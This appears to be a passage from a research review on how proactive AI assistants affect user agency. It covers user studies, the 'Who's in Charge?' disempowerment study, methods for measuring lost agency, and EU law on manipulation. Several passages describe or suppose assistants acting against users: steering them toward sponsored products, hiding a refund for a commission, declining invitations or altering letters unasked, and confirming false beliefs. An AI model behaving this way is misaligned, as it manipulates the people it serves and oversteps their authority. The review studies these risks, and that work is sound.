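Selecting a passage and waiting is close to asking for help with it. A pause in typing is a much weaker sign that a writer wants help, because the writer may be stuck or may be thinking hard. The less evidence the assistants had of what people wanted, the more often people ignored them.

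People ignored 58% of the tags, yet they rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timing. They often ignored a tag because they already knew what to write next, and ignoring it had no downside. Some also complained that a partner stayed silent when they wanted its help.

When a partner wrote text, people kept it 84% of the time. Several were uneasy about having the option to let the partner write text with every suggestion. One participant thought that people would come to click it every time, at the expense of their own creativity. He avoided it when he wanted to develop an idea himself.

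This is good evidence of how a few willing people used such a tool, but weak evidence of how it affected them. The study didn't include a comparison with an ordinary editor, and participants received $140 for a study that asked for at least four writing sessions, which gave them a reason to continue even if the partners annoyed them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish effects on learning or long-term agency, and that the suggestions may have influenced what writers noticed and which directions they took.

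### Help judged after the event

Assistants that accompany people all day have to guess even more about what they need. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built one for smart glasses that uses video, sound, movement and location to decide when to offer information such as bus times or price comparisons. They tested it on the daily lives of 20 students and researchers, whose average age was 24.

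The 20 participants judged ProAgent from recordings rather than by using it in daily life. They recorded 92 hours of commuting, shopping, working and eating, then reviewed the recordings and marked when they would have accepted help. Later they rated the help that ProAgent and three comparison systems produced from those recordings. Seventeen were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it daily. Fifteen said it was not intrusive, and the other five were neutral. The ratings of intrusiveness are partly guesswork, because nobody had received a message while crossing a road or talking to a friend.

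The complaints are more informative than the scores. Several participants found the comparison systems intrusive because they offered help whenever something relevant came into view. Some of these systems responded to subway advertisements while the participant was looking at a phone, but having an advertisement in view is poor evidence that a person is interested in it. ProAgent made similar mistakes, such as comparing prices for cheap everyday items when the user wanted this only for expensive ones. Some participants felt that price comparisons were promotional.

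Participants also disliked systems that asked whether they needed help instead of giving them the information. Visitors to the smart home had insisted on being asked, but that was before the assistant did something, such as turning down the music. Showing a bus's arrival time changes nothing and takes only a glance to read, so asking first gives the person a question to answer and delays the information.

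Participants sometimes accepted help they had not marked as wanted. For example, someone might leave a long spell of sitting unmarked, then find a reminder to get up acceptable after seeing it. This fits the argument that people can't ask for what they haven't thought of, but it may also mean that people readily approve of a reasonable suggestion once they see it. Their approval afterward isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

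### First reviews of dots

Reviewers have used the new consumer assistants in practice, but only for days or weeks. John Voorhees set up a dot at OpenAI's launch event and gave his first impressions in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026). The dot asked for access to more tools as his tasks required them, and he found that these requests "felt natural" rather than annoying. He was less happy that he had to authorise each of his Macs from the machine itself, which is awkward when he is working elsewhere, and he noted that Meta's Muse can avoid this by joining a private network of the user's devices. He also couldn't search his conversation with the dot, so he had to scroll back to find something it had given him earlier in the day.

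Voorhees's experience shows only that asking for permission can work well at first. A few days is too short to test for approval fatigue, which grew with the number of requests in the Claude Code study.

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, Graham Barlow wrote that his dot had spotted something he had completely missed. Reviews are likely to describe more successes like this than omissions, because a reviewer notices when an assistant finds a forgotten bill but may never learn about a message it left out as unimportant.

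The early users were also unusual because they subscribed to the more expensive plans. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told her a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people actually use the assistants. She writes that people generally received the launch well, but people who pay extra for a new assistant are probably keener on it than those who will find it included in a cheaper plan. These reports are anecdotes, which are enough to establish that such things happen, but not how often.

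### Advice that people asked for

The largest study of everyday use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs that an assistant might take over a person's judgement. To protect privacy, they used language models to read, classify and summarise the conversations.

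The models rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The first was the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a fantasy of persecution. The second was the risk that the user would hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner was a bad person. The third was the risk that the user would hand over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, as when people asked for word-for-word messages to send to someone they were dating. Sharma and colleagues call this potential rather than harm because people can sensibly defer to others, and a transcript seldom reveals what they truly value.

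Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. The 8% is a rough figure. Over 95% of the ratings the researchers checked were within one level of human ratings, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call mild could count as moderate.

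Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying the words weren't their own. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may not return to tell the assistant.

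Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when people had made judgements or taken actions that seemed not to be their own, as might be expected, since many of them had expressed regret. But ratings were above average when people had come to believe something false. Users seem to have given low ratings when they noticed the harm, and people who hold a false belief don't notice that it is false. The same problem arose in the simulation with Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories.

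The ratings don't prove that people prefer such answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. Few people leave ratings, and those who do may be unusual.

The study is also only indirect evidence about unrequested help, because users mostly requested this guidance. They asked what to say, whether they were in the wrong and what to do next. But an anticipatory assistant could learn from those requests. If someone has asked for a script before every difficult message, the assistant has strong evidence that they will want another, so under Horvitz's rule it should start drafting them unasked. Nobody has measured whether people would regret messages drafted unasked more often than the ones they requested.

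### Reading an acceptance rate

Claude Code users approved 97% of requests, often without reading them. The writers opened 42% of their partners' suggestions and were very satisfied. Much of the difference comes from design, because acceptance rates partly reflect how hard it is to refuse. Claude Code stopped work until the user answered, so approving was the quickest way to continue, while a writer could dismiss a suggestion by typing the next word.

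Users can also approve the same offer for different reasons. Suppose an assistant offers to decline a dinner invitation and the user taps "yes". The user may agree that staying in is better. They may not have read the offer, having approved nine calendar changes that morning. Or they may have wanted to go, but are already late in answering and can't face writing a different reply. The log would look the same in all three cases. The Claude Code study could detect inattention by planting commands that a tester had no good reason to approve, but few offers from a personal assistant are wrong enough for a company to use this method.

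People who switch a feature off distort the figures further, because they are no longer counted. In an invented example, 100 people all receive the same number of offers. Sixty like the offers and accept 80% of them, while 40 dislike them and accept 20%, so the overall rate is 56%. If 30 of the people who dislike the offers switch them off, the rate among those who remain is 71%. This looks like a large improvement to the company, although neither the assistant nor anyone's opinion of the offers has changed.

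In Claude Code the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because the people who turn off approval requests are likely to be those with the least patience for reading them. If the quarter of sessions that start without requests contain as many dangerous commands per session as the rest, and other users are as alert as the paid testers, then users would catch about 10% of dangerous commands, not 13.6%.

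## Ways to measure a loss of agency

Researchers need more than acceptance rates to tell whether an assistant has taken a decision away from its user, because a user who accepts a suggestion may agree with it or may not be paying attention. They can ask people how much control they feel they have, watch what they do, test the model behind the assistant, or withhold the assistant's help at random and compare the results.

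### Questionnaires

*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire designed to measure how far people feel in control of their actions in general. Respondents rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six describe having agency, such as "I am in full control of what I do", and seven describe lacking it, such as "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". Each set has its own score because the two were only moderately correlated (r = −0.39).

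The scale works fairly well as a measure of a lasting belief. When 91 students answered it again after two months, their first and second scores correlated at 0.78 for having agency and 0.74 for lacking it. Among 408 people from an Israeli online panel, the scores overlapped with related beliefs, such as belief in free will, but not enough to suggest that the scale measured only those beliefs. The researchers tested it in Hebrew, and *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, which adapts it into French, points out that other languages need their own checks.

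A score that barely changes in two months is unlikely to reflect what an assistant did last week. Someone whose assistant turned down a friend's invitation without telling them can still sincerely agree that they are in full control. The scale is more useful as a baseline, such as for checking whether people who already feel little control respond differently to unrequested help.

Other questionnaires cover a single system. In Wang and Pushkarna's *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people from the researchers' own institution spent 30 minutes making images, stories and videos with an AI tool that shows its assumptions and asks questions before it generates anything. They then rated its effect on four feelings from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning preserved. The average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75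 for authorship, meaning willingness to take public credit.

Participants who gave high ratings for agency also gave high ratings for control. The correlation was 0.95 across participants and 0.83 across 148 pairs of individual ratings. With only eight participants, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99, and the 148 pairs all come from the same eight people. The survey defined sense of agency as a feeling of being in control, so the two ratings measured nearly the same thing.

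The ownership question was more revealing. One participant felt no ownership of the result because the tool had offered him options at every step, and by the end he didn't know whether it was what he had wanted. His account comes close to describing steering, but a question about control could miss it because he made every selection himself. Low ownership can also have other causes. Another participant never feels ownership of AI output because the models learned from other artists' work. A low rating therefore needs a follow-up question about the reason.

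The high ratings are weak evidence that the tool protects agency. The study had no comparison group, so participants compared the tool with their usual ones from memory. They also rated a system from their own institution, and the researchers explained the purpose of the study just before the survey.

Users would find it harder to give polite answers to questions about specific decisions. A researcher could ask a user what the assistant decided for them this week and compare the answer with the assistant's log. If the user remembers two decisions and the log contains eleven, they may feel in control mainly because they don't know about the other nine.

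### Intentional binding

Psychologists have also looked for a measure that doesn't rely on asking people how much control they feel. People tend to judge the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone as shorter than the same delay between two events they only observe. This effect is called intentional binding, and many researchers treat it as an indirect sign of the sense of agency. Suppose a 1,500-millisecond delay feels like 1,450 milliseconds when people watch and 1,300 when they act. The binding effect is then 150 milliseconds.

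*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the effect weakens as a machine does more of the work. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading whenever another aircraft blocked its path. The researchers varied how much of this the autopilot did.

| Who chose the heading | Who set it | Who engaged it |
|---|---|---|
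| Person | Person | Person |
| Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings, although automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. The two measures had an average within-person correlation of −0.84. This is less impressive than it looks, because each person's correlation rested on four points, each at a different level of automation, and any two measures that respond to automation would correlate strongly.

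Participants who only engaged the manoeuvre were in a position similar to that of a user pressing an approval button. They pressed the same button as when they had chosen the heading themselves, but felt less responsible for the result. The comparison with full automation is weaker because participants in that condition pressed nothing and instead timed the delay from a light and a sound.

Researchers dispute whether binding has anything to do with agency. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* defends the link, arguing that binding requires an intentional act that causes the effect and that it varies with people's beliefs about their own agency. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, tested whether intention matters by comparing voluntary movements with passive ones. Participants judged the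 delay to be no shorter after voluntary movements. Both kinds of movement shortened the judged delay compared with an outside event, which suggests that the brain links events it can predict or perceive together, whether or not the person intended them. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports equally large binding effects in virtual reality with and without an intentional act.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) also conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the results of a movement are. If so, Berberian and colleagues' participants may have judged the delays differently because automation changed how well they could anticipate the sequence of events, or how closely they followed it.

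A measure that responds to automation on average may still provide little information about a particular person. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, found clear binding among 78 people, but those who showed more of it did not report a stronger sense of agency. In *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had at least one average effect opposite to the expected direction.

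Binding is also difficult to measure online, the obvious way to study users of an assistant. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues had some people type their estimate of a delay and others reproduce it by pressing a key twice. The two methods often gave opposite patterns, and only 136 of the 210 participants remained after the researchers excluded unusable data. Binding also requires an event that the user can time, so it can't be measured when an assistant declines an invitation while its user is asleep.

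### What users do

Behaviour can reveal a loss of control that people don't feel. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes judging assistants partly by whether people can still choose, refuse, correct and act independently after repeated use. It adds that such measures need baselines. Without baselines, several obvious indicators are easy to misread.

The reversal rate is the share of an assistant's unrequested actions that the user undoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant declines 200 invitations and the user reverses 10 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 5%, but if the user noticed only 40 refusals, they reversed 25% of the ones they knew about. That figure could also mislead, because people probably look hardest at refusals they already suspect are wrong. A fairer method is to show the user 20 of the 200 refusals, picked at random, and ask which they would undo if undoing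 them had no downside. Some people will still accept a refusal because the assistant has already sent it.

Time to override is how long a user takes to stop an unwanted action. Researchers can measure it by having the assistant begin a harmless planted mistake. Suppose 12 of 24 people stop it, after a median of 8 seconds, and the other 12 never notice. The share of people who stop the mistake before it takes effect, here 50%, is more informative than the median, which leaves out those who never noticed and so makes the control look better than it is. Recording separately when people notice the mistake and when they stop it also helps, since an unclear notification and a stop button that is hard to find need different fixes. People in a test are probably more alert than they would be at home, so even these results may overstate how well users can override the assistant.

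The number of options that people view before choosing might show whether an assistant has narrowed their choice. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of agency, describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more alternatives. However, a person who trusts a well-chosen list of three flats may lose nothing by not viewing thirty. A high count can also mislead, because an assistant can show many options but describe most of them unfavourably, as the chatbots did in the e-book experiment.

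Researchers could get a clearer answer by planting an option. In a search for flats, participants could first state what matters to them, and researchers could then include a flat that suits them best but is priced slightly above the budget the assistant uses as a filter. Researchers would compare the share of people who find that flat with and without the assistant. This works only where people can state their priorities beforehand, so it suits a search for flats better than a decision about whether to see a friend.

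Testing people without the assistant after they have used it for a while can show whether they have come to depend on it, provided that a similar group has worked without it for comparison. In another invented example, two groups score 70 out of 100 for writing difficult emails unaided. Three months later, the group with an assistant scores 71 without it, while the other group has improved to 78 through practice. The first group has missed 7 points of improvement, although comparing it only with its own earlier score would suggest a small benefit.

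Researchers should repeat the unaided test a few weeks later, because some of the difference may come from the awkwardness of losing a familiar tool. A lost skill isn't always a loss of agency, since few people who use a calculator miss long division. The loss matters more when people need the skill to judge the assistant's work or take over from it.

### Tests of models

Long studies of users can go out of date before they finish, because companies keep replacing the models. Benchmarks are faster because they test the model's replies to set messages. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of agency, with 500 messages for each behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and filtered them for quality, and o3, another OpenAI model, graded the replies.

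Every reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault on a list, with a minimum of zero. In one test, a student wants help understanding a result in statistics without a direct explanation. A reply loses 7 points for giving the full answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and 2 for giving no direction for further learning. One reply had all four faults and scored zero. Another asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment, and kept all 10 points. The 500 scores are averaged and expressed as a percentage.

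| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | 0.0–81.4% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% | 14.5–66.9% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% | 12.6–85.3% |
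| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | 2.1–80.5% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | 8.9–62.0% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | 9.2–93.5% |

An overall average can hide serious weaknesses. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 54.6%, but the lowest score of any model for avoiding value manipulation. Scores can also fall in newer models. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 13% to 24%.

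The newest models in these results date from August 2025, so the scores don't cover the assistants people use now. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) found that models still scored relatively low on user agency and cognition in more recent testing. They did particularly poorly at leaving planning to the user and at giving information in a way that preserves autonomy. The researchers tested models through APIs, without the learning modes that some finished products offer.

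Sturgeon and colleagues compared o3's grades with ratings of 900 of the replies by 468 people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The grading is reasonably consistent with human opinion, but people disagree a good deal about what supports agency. Three other AI graders ranked the models in nearly the same order as o3, so the ranking doesn't depend on one grader, though AI graders could share the same mistaken assumptions.

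The larger problem for anticipatory assistants is that every test consists of one message and one reply. The tests therefore don't cover when a model interrupts, whether it acts on a remark from last month or whether it sends a refund request unprompted. Some of the scoring is also debatable. An experienced user may leave a request vague on purpose and prefer a good guess to a question. Someone who knowingly asks the model to make a decision might feel that a refusal overrides their wishes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. A model trained to maximise them might ask a question before every trivial task.

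### Simulated users

Simulations can cover weeks of repeated suggestions, which single-message benchmarks leave out. A language model plays a person with a job, habits and preferences, goes through an imaginary week and rates the assistant's suggestions. The assistant then learns to get better ratings.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of this kind to train an assistant before real people used it. The simulated people differed in when they welcomed interruptions, which tasks mattered to them, how much control they wanted to keep, how they liked to be addressed, and how these preferences changed with the setting. The assistant then adapted to each user through simple feedback. In a study with 34 real people, participants preferred its responses more often than those of the comparison versions, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort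 over several sessions.

Simulated users' satisfaction ratings are useful evidence about timing and tone, where satisfaction is close to what designers want to measure. They are much weaker evidence about steering, because they measure how users feel about what the assistant showed them, not what it left out. For example, if a simulated user likes crime novels, an assistant might suggest a sponsored one at twice the price of an equally good one. The suggestion matches the user's profile and the user never sees the cheaper book, so the assistant gets the highest rating.

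A second weakness is the simulated user's profile. If the preferences in it never change, the test can't detect an assistant that would change a real user's preferences. If they can change, a high rating at the end may come from the altered preferences, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. The rise in satisfaction among the 34 real participants is similarly ambiguous, since either the assistant or the participants may have adapted.

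Simulations could still become good tests of steering if they scored something else, because their designers know what each simulated person wanted at the start and can run the same week with and without suggestions. They can also reveal the hidden book afterward and see whether the simulated user would switch. However, language models may not be swayed by the same things as people, or to the same degree.

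### A holdout test with a later review

Suppose researchers run a holdout test with 1,000 people, each choosing once between two phone contracts, X and Y. The assistant suggests X to a randomly chosen half and says nothing to the rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | With the suggestion (500 people) | Without it (500 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose X at the time | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
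| Kept X after a later review | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

The shift is 14 percentage points. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500) ≈ 0.06

or 6 points, so the true shift is probably between 8 and 20 points.

A month later, a reviewer tells both groups what the assistant suggests, why, and how much the suggestion raises the share who choose X. Everyone can then change contracts for free. The share with X falls to 52% among people who got the suggestion and stays at 48% among the others. So 10 of the 14 points count as steering, because users did not endorse that part of the shift. They apparently endorsed the other 4, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 6 points, so the true difference could be zero.

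The group without the suggestion helps rule out the explanation that X simply turned out to be a bad contract, since people in that group would then have left it too. But researchers need to look at each group's figures as well as the gap between them. Suppose that nobody who got the suggestion had left X, and that the share with X in the other group had risen from 48% to 58% once they heard about it. The gap would again shrink from 14 points to 4, but in this case the suggestion would have given people something they wanted, as the message about the television refund did.

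Several things could bias the review:

- People may defend a contract because they already have it, which would hide some of the steering.
- A reviewer who says that the assistant "manipulated" them may annoy people into giving up a contract they like.
- The unhappiest users may have left the service before the review, or may not answer.
- If changing contracts takes an hour on the phone, many people will keep one they no longer want.
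- An explanation written by the company that earns a commission on X may leave out the commission.

Researchers can reduce these problems by using an independent reviewer, randomly varying the wording, and counting the people who don't respond. These steps wouldn't help with a convert like Bob, so researchers should also compare the review with what people said before the test about what influence they would accept.

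Researchers can also choose whether to randomise individual suggestions or people. If the same person gets a suggestion on Monday and none on Tuesday, Monday's suggestion may still affect Tuesday's choice, which would make the measured shift too small. Assigning each person to weeks either with or without suggestions avoids this and can detect habits, but it needs more participants. To study unrequested actions, researchers can add a group for whom the assistant acts without asking and compare it with the group that receives an offer, as in the organ donation experiment.

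When suggestions are withheld for a test, some people miss one they would have liked, so a company might want to withhold only 5% of them. With 1,000 occasions, that leaves 50 without a suggestion, and the margin of error grows to about 14 points, as large as the shift. Getting back to 6 points takes about 5,400 occasions, 270 of them without a suggestion. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many, but an outside researcher would find it hard. Such tests should not withhold warnings about urgent dangers, such as a harmful combination of medicines.

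### A small set of measures

A holdout test can't show whether someone could stop the assistant, so researchers also need other measures. A small set can cover each part of agency.

| What to measure | Test | What makes the result meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Forming goals | People write down their goals before and after several weeks with suggestions switched on or off at random | A later review of any changes, with the assistant's influence explained |
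| Choosing among visible options | A holdout test, plus a planted option that suits the user better than anything the assistant shows | Priorities that people state in advance, and a free chance to switch |
| Starting, stopping and reversing | The share of planted mistakes that users stop in time, and of randomly chosen actions that they would undo | Users who don't know which actions the researchers planted |
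| Keeping these abilities over time | Unaided performance after months of use | A similar group that worked without the assistant |
| Sense of agency | Questions about control and ownership of particular decisions | The assistant's log, to show which decisions people didn't know about |

An assistant can take a decision away from the user even when the outcome would have been the same. To catch these cases, reviewers can include some of the assistant's correct actions and ask whether the user would have wanted to decide.

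Some of these tests take much more time and effort than others. A company could test 24 new users with planted mistakes before each release, much as car makers can test a screen, and could run a small holdout all the time. Measuring goals and unaided performance takes months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Researchers could still learn something from those results about the kind of help people received, provided they recorded how often the assistant made offers, how often it acted and what it left out.

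## Design limits and the evidence for each

A company that finds steering in its tests still has to decide what to change, and the law determines part of that decision. The European Union has gone furthest. It bans some manipulative AI systems and manipulative design on online platforms, and is now considering rules for assistants that buy things.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation, has applied since February 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system breaks the ban only if it meets all four of these conditions:

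- somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

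The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. The guidelines are not binding. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission interprets the second and third conditions fairly broadly. A system can break the rule without anyone intending the manipulation, if it learns manipulative behavior from its training data or from user feedback. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The chatbots that gave unsponsored books short, flat descriptions did something close to this.

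But those chatbots would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because a slightly worse novel is not significant harm. The Commission's examples are much more serious, such as a wellbeing chatbot that pushes people into exercise that gives them heart attacks. The Act does mention harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up many small losses. However, the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It also excludes incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

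Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, as quoted in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no harm threshold. But it usually doesn't cover an assistant that privately reads someone's mail, because an online platform is a service that publishes its users' material, such as a marketplace or social network. It also excludes practices that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law already covers.

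That 2005 directive is the most useful existing law against steering by sellers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and a seller can break it even with accurate information if the presentation misleads. An assistant that hides a $300 refund and promotes a larger television may therefore already be illegal. But authorities have to prove such cases one by one, and the directive covers only commercial practices.

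### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force. They would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), a collection of expert comments.

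Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers, such as software that reorders household supplies unprompted. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that consumers would have to choose one of three settings on first use: confirm every contract, only some, or none. They could change the setting at any time. The criteria for the middle setting could include a maximum price or an expiry date for the permission, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Before asking for confirmation, the assistant would have to show the price and the seller.

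The strictest rule concerns conflicts of interest. If the assistant's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer had opted out of all confirmations. According to Legal 500, only an assistant without such a conflict could buy things without confirmation.

The table gives the likely result for five cases, though a court might see some of them differently.

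| Case | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Digital Fairness Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a refund and promotes a larger television for a commission | Escapes, because the harm is small | Escapes, unless a platform runs the assistant, and even then consumer law takes over | Covered |
| Wrongly infers a taste for large screens, with no commercial stake | Escapes, because it uses no manipulative technique | Escapes | Largely escapes, though the user's confirmation setting applies |
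| Declines a friend's lunch invitation unasked | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes, because there is no contract |
| Shifts a writer's view of the death penalty through autocomplete | Possible if the slant is deliberate, but significant harm is hard to show | Escapes, unless a platform offers the autocomplete | Escapes, because nobody is buying anything |
| Writes a letter suspending an investment when the user asked to cancel it | Possible if the loss is large and the provider took no precautions | Escapes | Probably escapes |

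The gaps are largest where no payment is involved and where the assistant makes an honest mistake. British law also focuses on consumers. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes a UK paper that lists the erosion of consumer agency as a risk, and says that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system is responsible for the conduct. Fines in the UK can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

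### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave and cover many cases that the law misses. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec tell the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. They also tell it not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. On longer tasks, the model should stay within the scope of autonomy the user has agreed to, keep side effects small, and check with the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

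The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution limits the model to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If the model would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that something is wrong. The constitution allows people to rely on the model if they would endorse this on reflection, which is close to the endorsement test for steering. It calls for particular caution just before destructive actions. It also prohibits the model from doing something other than what the user requested, which rules out substituting a different letter for the one they asked for.

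Models don't always follow such rules, as Yang's tests with a simulated founder showed. And the rules apply only to the model, while people elsewhere in the company decide whether it earns commissions, how often it may send messages and what the default settings are. Limits on the product have to cover those decisions too.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests several design limits: "why now" explanations, interruption budgets, adjustable levels of initiative and ladders of permission. It presents them as ideas for future research and gives no test results. Most of the evidence for eight possible limits has to come from studies of other questions.

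### Offers for acts that are hard to undo

The first limit is that an assistant should offer to act instead of acting whenever the user could not easily restore the situation. An assistant can withdraw a refund request, for example, but it can't undo a refusal that a friend has already read. An undo button may not be enough, since a calendar can restore an invitation after the host has given the seat to someone else.

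The limit protects people's control over what happens. The threshold rule supports it, because the longer a mistake takes to repair, the more confident the assistant must be before it acts alone. Army pilots understood the situation better when they had agreed to a switch in automation. People tend to keep defaults, so they may leave an assistant's unwanted act in place even when they could reverse it. But no experiment has compared an AI assistant's offers with real, consequential acts that it takes unasked. Asking also protects people only if they read the question, as shown when professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in Claude Code.

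This limit means that users can miss the last cheap seat because they are asleep or busy. They can avoid some of these losses without giving the assistant broad permission to buy travel, by authorising a specific act in advance, such as buying a ticket to Lisbon if the price falls below €80 by Thursday.

To check compliance, an auditor could create test accounts with situations that might prompt the assistant to act, such as a party that clashes with a dentist's appointment, and count the messages it sends without approval. The auditor should also try to reverse a sample of the actions the company calls reversible.

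### Separate settings for each kind of task

An assistant can extend a user's permission beyond the task the user had in mind. Someone who lets an assistant claim refunds for televisions may not want it to return a present from an aunt. Letting users set the assistant's degree of initiative separately for refunds, invitations, purchases and messages would limit this. Article 26 would partly do this, but only for contracts.

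The writers who set up AI partners showed that people can anticipate some of their own needs, and they benefited from thinking about when they would want help. But they often had to repeat the setup for their next piece, and people in the flight simulator found it a burden to switch on automation themselves. The evidence for letting users choose the settings is partial, because no study of assistants has compared settings chosen by users with the same settings chosen by someone else.

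The obvious drawback of giving users more controls is another page of settings. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes this complaint about the proposed EU law's treatment of addictive features such as autoplay. Companies would largely just have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects confusing controls to frustrate people as cookie banners did, and expects that frustration to become an argument for weaker rules.

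Assistants can reduce this burden by only making offers at first and asking about wider permission as tasks come up. For example, after a user approves a third refund claim for a faulty product, the assistant could ask whether to file such claims on its own for the next six months, for purchases under €50. A company could test the settings on people who have never used them. Each person would try to stop the assistant from answering invitations while still letting it handle refunds, and the testers would then send an invitation to check whether the setting works.

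### A cap on interruptions

The threshold rule can justify far too many offers if it is applied to each one separately. In the invitation example, an offer was worthwhile at about 6% confidence. An assistant whose offers were all just above that threshold would make about 16 unwanted offers for each wanted one. Every offer would meet the rule, but the user would soon stop reading them.

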